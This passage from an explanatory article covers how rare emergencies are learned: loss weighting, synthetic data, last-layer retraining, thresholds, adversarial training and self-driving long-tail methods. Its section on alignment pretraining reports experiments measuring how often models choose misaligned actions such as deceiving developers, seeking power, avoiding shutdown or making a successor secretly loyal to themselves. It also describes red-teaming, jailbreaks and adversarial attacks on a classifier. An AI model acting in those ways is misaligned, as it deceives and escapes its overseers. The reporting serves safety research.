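| 10,000 | 50% | 400 |

The 100 emergencies cause nearly all of the drop to 900. Together they carry a third of the weight, so they contribute (1/3)²/100, or 1/900, to the variance of the average. Random error grows with the square root of the variance, so the weighted average is about 33 times as noisy as the unweighted one.

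Oversampling can reduce the noise between batches, but it can't make 100 emergencies more informative. The model would see each emergency 5,000 times for every pass through the ordinary conversations. It could then memorize the messages instead of learning to recognize the danger. A labeling error in one of the emergencies would also count 5,000 times. The effect of loss weights can also fade if training continues long enough.

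More examples of emergencies would help with all of this except the fading. If the developer had 10,000 different emergencies instead of 100, a weight of 50 would still give them a third of the total, and the effective sample size would be about 87,000. But at a base rate of one in 10,000, the developer would have to search about 99 million conversations to find another 9,900. The main attraction of *synthetic data* is that it avoids this search, because a language model can write any number of examples. But the calculation holds only if the new examples are as varied as real ones, and 9,900 rewordings of the same gas leak would add little.

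### Synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining*

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested synthetic documents on a large scale. The rare situations were ones where an AI system could deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. The web contains plenty of discussion, including science fiction, of AI systems behaving badly in such situations, and the researchers suspected that models learn from this to expect the same behavior of themselves.

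The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words) of web text. Next came *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected set of data, here 50 billion tokens. They trained one model on only these data. For another, they added synthetic documents about AIs that face a high-stakes choice and act well, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories, and they often explained why the AI rejected the harmful option.

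The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one *misaligned* action, meaning one that goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 good-behavior documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

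| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on questions without matching documents matters more, because it shows that the model didn't just memorize answers to particular questions. These questions were still close to the training documents, since both covered the same kinds of AI risk and the same model wrote all the questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI, presumably because a model can hardly learn how to act in a situation that its training data never mention.

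The effect persisted after *post-training*, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. Without that instruction, the rates were 35% and 13%. The difference also remained after another 700 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice questions.

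After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has had more exposure to it, much as an earlier experiment found with toxic text. But when the model was trained on such documents only in the last stages of pretraining, it made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model, at about 42%.

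Adding documents late would be much cheaper for developers than repeating pretraining. Before post-training, models given good examples only during mid-training made misaligned choices 6% of the time, slightly less than the 9% for models given them throughout, and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the mid-training-only models did worse, at 14% against 9% with the instruction to be harmless and 24% against 13% without it. Mid-training alone delivered between half and four-fifths of the lasting benefit, depending on the instruction.

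The documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, accuracy on an easy science test dropped from 85% to 74%, but the score for following instructions didn't change. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The researchers also tried two sets of fictional stories. One inserted a kind and steadfast AI companion into classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other featured a virtuous character governed by a list of principles. Both did substantially worse than the main documents, even though the first set contained more tokens. Most of the stories took place outside the high-stakes settings in the test, so the result may mean that good conduct in mild situations transfers poorly to severe ones. But many of the stories'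 tokens also went to plot and scenery, and the stories resembled the test questions less than the main documents did. The experiment, which used models trained on the filtered web text, can't separate these explanations.

The study measured choices between two written options and did not examine the models' internal representations. A model could do well by learning to favor the option that sounds more responsible. Every question presented a high-stakes choice, so the test could not show whether the model would raise false alarms in ordinary conversations. The documents also did not protect the models from later fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, after which all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, whatever their pretraining data.

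### How long the effect lasts and when to start

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test from March 2026. The company trained models about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents and then trained them to reason, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, but the differences were smaller.

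The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic chat tests and, on average, disappeared in tests where the model acted as an agent. In chat, documents about badly behaved AIs often helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may work by making the subject more prominent to the model. If so, giving a rare situation a larger share of the data can help a model notice it without teaching the model what to do.

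A small amount of contrary data can also outweigh a large amount of mid-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping company whose dispatcher could either follow a charter or maximize profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked.

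In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on only five of the charter's seven rules. Mid-training on the full charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Developers who hope to prepare models for emergencies by describing them in training documents would need a much stronger effect. The effect was even weaker when the mid-training documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them.

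Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used much less data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated good AI assistants with compassion for animals raised its score on a test of such compassion to 77%, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers. The documents contained far more text than the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect Tice and colleagues found lasted longer, but they used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

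Starting earlier may deepen the effect. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the documents in pretraining. Models trained on the reflections from the beginning followed the intended values more closely, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models trained on them only at the end. On risky choices in those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in a model with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training data. Adding reflections only at the end was enough for resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

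Minder and colleagues' results may be compatible with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding documents late in training gives much of the benefit. Tice and colleagues tested situations close to their documents, where a late addition may be enough. Minder and colleagues found that starting early helped most on problems further from the training data, and emergencies that no one anticipated are more like those problems.

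These behavioral tests don't show whether extra data change a model's representations. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% or after 60% of training. The data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some models, a tag marking harmful text. A linear probe on the model's last layer separated safe from harmful text better when the safety data began earlier. The effect was slight without the tag and larger with it. Models given safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the improvement may come partly from quantity.

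The models with the clearest internal separation did not always give the safest answers. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were generally those that started after 20% or 60% of training. Starting at the beginning worked best when Sam and colleagues instead used a method that repeatedly discarded the drafts the model rated most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag.

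## The view that the readout needs fixing, not the features

Sam and colleagues found that clear internal features don't guarantee safe answers. Developers could therefore leave a model's features alone and correct only its readout, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining.

In a classifier, the features are the numbers that reach the last layer, and the last layer turns them into a score for each class:

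score of class k = wₖ·h + bₖ

Here h is the list of features, wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is an offset. All classes share the features, so thousands of photographs of common birds can teach a network about beaks and wings, which also help to identify a rare bird. But each class has its own weights in the last layer, and they depend heavily on that class's own examples. A shortage of examples should therefore harm the last layer more than the features.

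### Rebalancing the last layer

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, using a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes that ranged in size from 1,280 training images down to five. They trained a network on the images at their natural frequencies, froze the features, and retrained only the last layer while showing every class equally often. The test set had the same number of images in each class.

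| Training | Common classes (over 100 images) | Rare classes (under 20 images) | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, natural frequencies | 65.9% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, classes equally often | 61.8% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Natural frequencies, then only the last layer retrained | 61.5% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Natural frequencies, then the whole network retrained | 55.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

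The first and third networks have identical features, so a poor last layer accounts for a loss of at least 19 points on the rare classes. Showing the classes equally often from the start helped much less, and showing them at their natural frequencies produced the best features overall.

Kang and colleagues also noticed that common classes had longer weight vectors, which raises their scores and makes the network choose them too often. Dividing each vector by a power of its length corrects this without retraining. On images of 365 kinds of scene, this raised accuracy on rare classes from 8.2% to 31.8%, while accuracy on common classes fell from 45.7% to 37.8%.

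Later work found that the features could be improved too. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (Alshammari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. Careful tuning of weight decay raised overall accuracy from 38.4% to 46.1%, but accuracy on rare classes rose only from 11.4% to 12.2%. Rescaling the last layer then raised rare-class accuracy to 30.1%. The same rescaling with the original features gave 25.9%. Correcting the readout therefore added 14 to 18 points on rare classes, while improving the features added about four after rescaling.

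Giving rare classes more weight while a model is still learning its features can make those features worse. In *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, Hasegawa and Sato (2023) measured how well features separate the classes by dividing the variance between classes by the variance within them. On one dataset, this ratio was 42 after ordinary training and 24 after training with class weights. Accuracy on rare classes was also lower with class weights, at 5.6% compared with 11.9%. Adding weight decay raised both ratios, to 107 for ordinary training and 67 with class weights. These models were all image classifiers of modest size, and nobody has run the equivalent comparison on how a large language model handles emergencies.

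### Exceptions to a common pattern

Many emergencies are exceptions that look like ordinary cases, rather than a class of their own. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied such exceptions with the Waterbirds image dataset. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background or a landbird on a water background. Researchers usually judge a model on this dataset by its *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst.

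One network, trained on images in which every bird appeared on its usual background, had a worst-group accuracy of 38%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost matching a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned features for the birds but relied on the background when both were present.

They then retrained only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic online comments with the language model BERT. On classifying hair color in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 1% of the data, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, with groups weighted by their original frequencies, fell by about four or five points in each task, so retraining prevented some mistakes on exceptions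 but caused a larger number on ordinary cases.

The networks in these tests had already been trained on other large collections of images or text, which probably supplied many of the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in some simpler tasks without such pretraining. A chatbot is trained on a far wider range of text than any of these networks, which should make this view more plausible for chatbots.

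Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method works. They separately varied the proportion of exceptions in the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining the last layer helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. It produced about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with the same balance. This supports the claim that the features were adequate, since changing them as well brought little extra benefit. But it also means that the correction depends on having examples of the exceptions, so it won't help a developer who cannot find examples of emergencies.

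Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a partial remedy that needs no labels for the exceptions. Training a last layer tends to favor small weights, and a feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to influence the prediction. If the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, relying on it incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty for large weights. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated.

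In an artificial test where a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. A chatbot's internal activity probably varies much more with the subject of a message than with whether someone is in danger, so a readout for emergencies could be similarly biased toward the subject. Holstege and colleagues describe corrections to the last layer as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient.

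### Why loss weights can fade

The alternative is to multiply the loss on rare examples, and Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this can stop working. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.)

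To see why, suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly. Let m be an example's *margin*, meaning how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins, the usual loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by a weight w gives:

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

A weight of 5,000 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 5,000, or about 8.5, from the margin. But the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, so the margins keep growing while the 8.5 stays fixed.

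Imagine that the last layer places an ordinary message at 0 and an emergency at 1, and has to put a boundary t between them. If a is the steepness of the score, the loss is approximately e^(−at) + 5,000 × e^(−a(1−t)), which is lowest at:

t = 1/2 − ln(5,000) / (2a)

At a steepness of 20, the boundary is at 0.29, so the network classifies anything above 0.29 as an emergency. The boundary moves to 0.46 at a steepness of 100 and to 0.496 at 1,000. As the steepness increases, the boundary approaches the midpoint regardless of the weight.

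The midpoint is the simplest case of a *maximum-margin* boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to this boundary when the classes are separable. The boundary's position depends on where the examples are, not on how heavily each one is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of how the effect of weighting fades in deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading in a small experiment on photographs.

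Penalizing large model weights can preserve some of the effect of loss weights, because it limits how steep the score can become. Byrd and Lipton found this with one such penalty, but the developer then has to choose the penalty's strength as well as the loss weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a penalty does not help if it is too small to affect training accuracy much. Results from Alshammari and colleagues fit this account. Retraining the last layer with class weights alone raised accuracy on rare classes only from 12.2% to 13.6%, but adding weight decay, which penalizes large model weights, raised it to 31.8%.

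The weights also lose their effect slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that convergence to the maximum-margin boundary is only logarithmic, and Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. In Byrd and Lipton's test on BERT, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Many developers would therefore stop training long before the weights lost their effect.

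Until then, weights can speed up the learning of rare cases. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights based on the square root of frequency made the network learn every distinction at about the same speed but did not change the final result. This may help explain why the square root worked well in the earlier experiments on language models.

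### Many passes over a small set, or one pass over the web

The fading argument applies only if the network can fit every example perfectly and training continues long after it does. A developer who fine-tunes a large model for many passes on a few hundred emergencies could easily meet both conditions.

Pretraining on web text is different because the same opening can usually continue in many ways, so no setting of the parameters brings the loss to zero, and the margins can't grow forever. Suppose that one in ten messages with a certain wording is dangerous. The prediction with the lowest loss is a 10% chance of danger. Counting each dangerous message nine times raises that to 50%, and further training on fresh messages doesn't change it. Pretraining also uses each document only once, so the weight applies before the model has fitted the example, while the loss is still sizeable.

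Uncertainty in the outcomes preserves the weights' effect only if the model cannot memorize those outcomes. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabeled 5% of their training images, the networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still lost their effect.

Some evidence suggests that loss weights matter in language-model pretraining. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) varied the weights while keeping the model, the data and the amount of training fixed. Its method for choosing weights during training settled near ratios of 1:2 and 1:3 between two kinds of data, and ended up performing about as well as a fixed ratio of 1:2. Those ratios are far smaller than a weight of 5,000 on emergencies, for which there is no similar test.

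### When to treat a message as an emergency

A developer can also take the stakes into account after training, by changing how much evidence of danger the system needs before it acts. Let p be the probability that a message describes a real emergency. If the system acts, it pays the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it pays the cost of a miss with probability p. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

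p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the *cost-sensitive threshold*:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

In the earlier example, a missed emergency carries a loss of 5,000 units. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1, the threshold for flagging a message is a 1/5,001 chance of an emergency, or about 0.02%. A classifier that picks the more probable answer uses a threshold of 50%, so it would ignore a message with a 10% chance of being an emergency. Memorizing a doubtful "harmless" label leads to the same mistake.

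The threshold of 0.02% is only twice the base rate of 0.01%, so the system should act on any message whose content is at least twice as likely to appear in an emergency as in an ordinary conversation. This would produce many false alarms but can still reduce total harm. The detector from the first example, with 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, would reduce it from 500,000 units to about 15,000, including the harm from false alarms.

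This depends on false alarms doing little harm. Offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it may do very little harm, but calling an unnecessary ambulance does much more, and people may start to ignore a system that raises the alarm too often. If a false alarm counts as 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 1%.

For a model with accurate probabilities, changing the threshold has the same effect as weighting the loss. Giving emergencies a weight of 5,000 in training changes the model's ideal prediction from p to 5,000p / (5,000p + 1 − p), which exceeds 50% exactly when p exceeds 0.02%. Lowering the threshold to 0.02% produces the same decisions without reducing the effective sample size, and the developer can change it later without retraining.

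*Logit adjustment*, a related method, changes each class's score according to its frequency. In the version Hasegawa and Sato describe, the developer subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. With two classes, this amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate, here 0.01%. In their experiments, it raised accuracy on rare classes from 13.9% to 30.9% with no further training. But the method is designed for equal accuracy on every class, so it suits emergencies only if the harm from a miss happens to be proportional to the rarity of emergencies.

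### Probabilities near 0.02%

The rule works only if the model can distinguish a probability of 0.002% from one of 0.2%, and ordinary training barely penalizes confusing the two. Suppose the true probability for some message is 0.2% and the model predicts 0.002%. This error raises the expected loss by about 0.007, while a coin-flip guess between two answers has a loss of 0.69. But the error also puts the message below the threshold, and ignoring the message has an expected cost of 10 units, compared with about 1 for acting on it.

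Checking such predictions is also difficult. Among 100,000 messages that each have a 0.02% chance of being an emergency, about 20 would be emergencies, and the count would often be off by four or five by chance. Somebody would have to read all 100,000 to count them. Long training on a small dataset makes the predictions worse, because the growing margins that weaken the effect of loss weights also push the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1.

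A high AUROC, like that of Basu and colleagues' probe for medical hazards, doesn't solve this problem. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but far fewer messages would pass the threshold. A developer with a good ranking could instead choose the cutoff that minimizes a weighted total of false alarms and missed emergencies on a labeled test set. False alarms are easy to count because ordinary conversations are plentiful, but estimating the rate of missed emergencies still requires many emergencies, including the unusual ones the system is most likely to miss.

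A chatbot also has no built-in output for the probability of danger, because its readout selects the next word. To apply the threshold, a developer would have to add a separate classifier, such as a probe on the model's internal activity, and decide what the chatbot should do when the classifier flags danger.

### Distinctions missing from the features

If two messages produce the same features, every readout gives them the same score, so changing the threshold or retraining the last layer can't separate them. In practice the features are more likely to differ slightly, but a readout trained on a few examples may fail to separate that difference from noise.

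Kirichenko and colleagues found a case close to this limit. They trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not tell cars from trucks with high accuracy. When the digit was misleading in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could tell them apart almost as well as a network trained without the digits. In this harder task, the network needed some exceptions for the features to form, but a small share was enough.

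The features of several rare classes can also converge on the same direction, a known effect that Hasegawa and Sato describe as *minority collapse*. A readout might then detect that a message is unusual but be unable to tell an overdose from an allergic reaction. They cite work showing that suitable weight decay prevents the collapse.

Even with a corrected last layer, Kang and colleagues' network correctly classified only 27% of images from rare classes, compared with 61.5% from common ones. The remaining gap could come from weak features or from having too few examples to train the last layer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The exceptions in Waterbirds were less affected by these problems, because a waterbird over land combines two things that are each common in the data.

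Recognizing some emergencies depends on noticing a rare detail. For example, a headache that goes away whenever the person leaves the house can be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. If the model's features for a message describing this headache are the same as for any other headache, a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every other headache.

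## The view that failures must be searched for or simulated

Memorizing, upweighting and correcting the readout all require examples of the danger. If the training data contain no message about a headache that clears up outdoors, multiplying the loss on such messages by 5,000 changes nothing. A developer who waits for examples will get the first ones from real accidents. Some researchers therefore want developers to produce examples themselves before release, by searching for inputs that make the model fail or by simulating dangerous situations.

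A deliberate search can also find rare failures faster than ordinary use reveals them. In the earlier example, a million conversations give the developer only ten missed emergencies, but someone who tries to fool the model may find that many in an afternoon. Manipulators will try to fool it after release, so the frequency of an attack in past data is a poor guide to its later frequency.

### Catastrophes that must not happen even once

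In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a model of learning in which some events are catastrophes that the developer is not willing to let happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The cost-sensitive threshold balances missed emergencies against false alarms, whereas in Christiano's model the system should earn as much reward as it can without ever making a catastrophic decision.

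Each episode produces a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, the developer can show any transcript to an *oracle*, such as a human analyst, who judges whether it is catastrophic. After release, there is no time to do this. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The transcripts can be imaginary, so training can start before the system has done anything in the real world.

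With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer could make the system safe by repeating a simple loop before every real episode:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and return to step 1.
3. If it finds none, let the system act.

The loop must eventually stop finding catastrophes. Each one adds a training example, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of examples to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophes. Step 2 can therefore happen at most that many times, plus once for each real episode. This argument depends on the existence of a catastrophe-free policy. Some environments end badly whatever the system does, so such a policy might not exist if the oracle judged outcomes alone. The oracle therefore has to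 judge the system's decisions. Christiano also noted that a human analyst might not recognize a catastrophic action by a very capable system, and would need help from other AI systems.

Step 1 is the impractical part, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

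*Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which chooses the situations. The adversary earns +1 for causing a catastrophe and −1 for failing to. Each time it succeeds, the transcript goes into the system's training data. Once the adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the system moves on to a real episode. The developer has to hope that a situation the adversary couldn't find won't arise in the world either. Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

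### Redwood's test with fictional injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their system added one sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and they used any new injury to a character as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected them until one seemed safe. The classifier's first training set had 166,210 labeled examples, 10% of which were labeled as containing a new injury.

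Contractors then attacked the classifier. They wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into another 12,514. The contractors produced a further 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. In an informal trial, one contractor found a successful attack every 20 minutes with the word-replacement feature, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

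Without a filter, about 2.4% of the proposed sentences were injurious. The original classifier reduced this to about 0.003%, and the classifier with all the adversarial training reached 0.002%. The difference between the two classifiers means little, because each missed only two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a random test set.

Most of the improvement came from the threshold. The researchers rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet human raters preferred the filtered output to the unfiltered output 49% of the time. A false alarm in this task only requires another attempt at the sentence, so a very low threshold does little harm.

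Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find each attack. But the researchers later concluded that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first public account had been too positive. One researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Daniel Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing."

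The researchers blamed the way they had searched for failures more than the idea of searching for them. The contractors' task was to lower the classifier's score while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier. The classifier therefore saw few examples of blatant injuries in strange prose. The team also updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and suspected that it had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style. It was a small model that had not even fitted its adversarial examples well, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a larger one could learn.

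Newer methods automate more of the search. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a language model writes candidate examples, a panel of models checks them, and the program groups the failures into recurring kinds. It then learns which kinds are most useful for retraining. A small language model's accuracy rose from 88% to 93%, from 75% to 81% and from 55% to 72% on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These gains are useful but far short of the reliability that Christiano's model requires.

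Adversarial training of chatbots can also reward a shallow defense. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. The training can then fail to test whether the model would correct itself after starting an unsafe answer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, regularly misses failures before release. A public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers.

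### The curse of rarity

A different argument for searching, from driving, is that collecting more ordinary data hardly helps. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that almost no moment of driving contains information about crashes. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an equally safe driverless car would have to drive that far, on average, to record one.

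The problem goes beyond the wait. Let Xᵢ be the change in the parameters that moment i of driving calls for. The training program estimates the best change from the average:

estimate = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Suppose the car already drives well in ordinary traffic. Ordinary moments still call for small changes, but in directions that cancel out on average, so they contribute only noise. Setting X to zero for every ordinary moment leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged. If the changes are about as large in ordinary moments as in dangerous ones, Liu and Feng prove that this also reduces the variance at least in proportion to ρ, the share of moments that are dangerous:

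variance without ordinary moments ≤ ρ × variance with them

If one moment in a million is dangerous, removing the others reduces the noise as much as collecting a million times as much data. This holds only if the car has already mastered ordinary driving; otherwise, the ordinary moments would also carry information.

The hard part is deciding which moments to keep. Liu and Feng explain that the car needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what prevents a crash. Dangerous moments also have little in common, because traffic varies in so many ways, including the weather, the road and the behavior of everyone on it. Methods that deliberately sample rare events have mostly worked only on short scenes with a few other vehicles.

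Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, estimated how much training a rare case needs. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, the rare case has probability p and always pushes the parameters in the same direction, so its effect after T training steps is about pT. Common cases with more than one right answer push at random. Their combined effect grows like a random walk, to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Dividing one by the other gives:

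signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p × √(T × d)

The model learns the case only once the ratio reaches about 1, which takes around 1/(d × p²) steps, so a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. With 1,000 dimensions, a case with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 100,000 steps, during which it appears ten times. A case with a probability of one in a million needs about a billion steps, during which it appears 1,000 times. If this is right, rare cases need more examples than common ones, as well as more steps. But the derivation is for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, and Mobileye sells technology designed to get around the problem.

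### What Mobileye and Waymo say they do

Mobileye and Waymo both published accounts of their methods in 2026. These are company statements.

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, the main example is a motorcycle rider who has fallen and lies in the road facing traffic. A car could always fail in this situation and still have a good average record. Training on the single worst example instead of the average would be risky, since the worst example is often a labeling error. Their compromise is to look for the worst kind of situation:

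choose the model that minimizes the highest average loss over variations of any one scenario

Mobileye uses a version of Christiano's game in which the adversary chooses scenarios. The adversary is Meteor, an AI agent with access to millions of hours of recorded driving. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause, for example that the car's vision system misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches the recordings for descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs" and checks whether the system does much worse than average on the matching clips. If so, those clips go into training.

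When recordings run out, a simulator called Genario generates photorealistic variations in other weather, light and road layouts. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that Meteor does not search for "black swan" events, combinations of conditions that are essentially unrepeatable. Excluding them makes the search feasible, but it means giving up Christiano's aim of ruling out every catastrophe. Meteor also starts from failures on data the company already has, and it can search only for situations it can describe. Neither Mobileye post gives failure rates before and after the extra training.

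Waymo relies heavily on simulation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient because the other cars don't respond to the simulated car. In Waymo's *closed-loop* simulation, other cars react when the simulated car brakes or swerves, so it can practice events such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes. An AI system called the Critic looks for bad driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. A separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

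Some failures have persisted despite these methods. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety."

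Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for its vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and one for their not staying stopped when police signaled by hand. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy.

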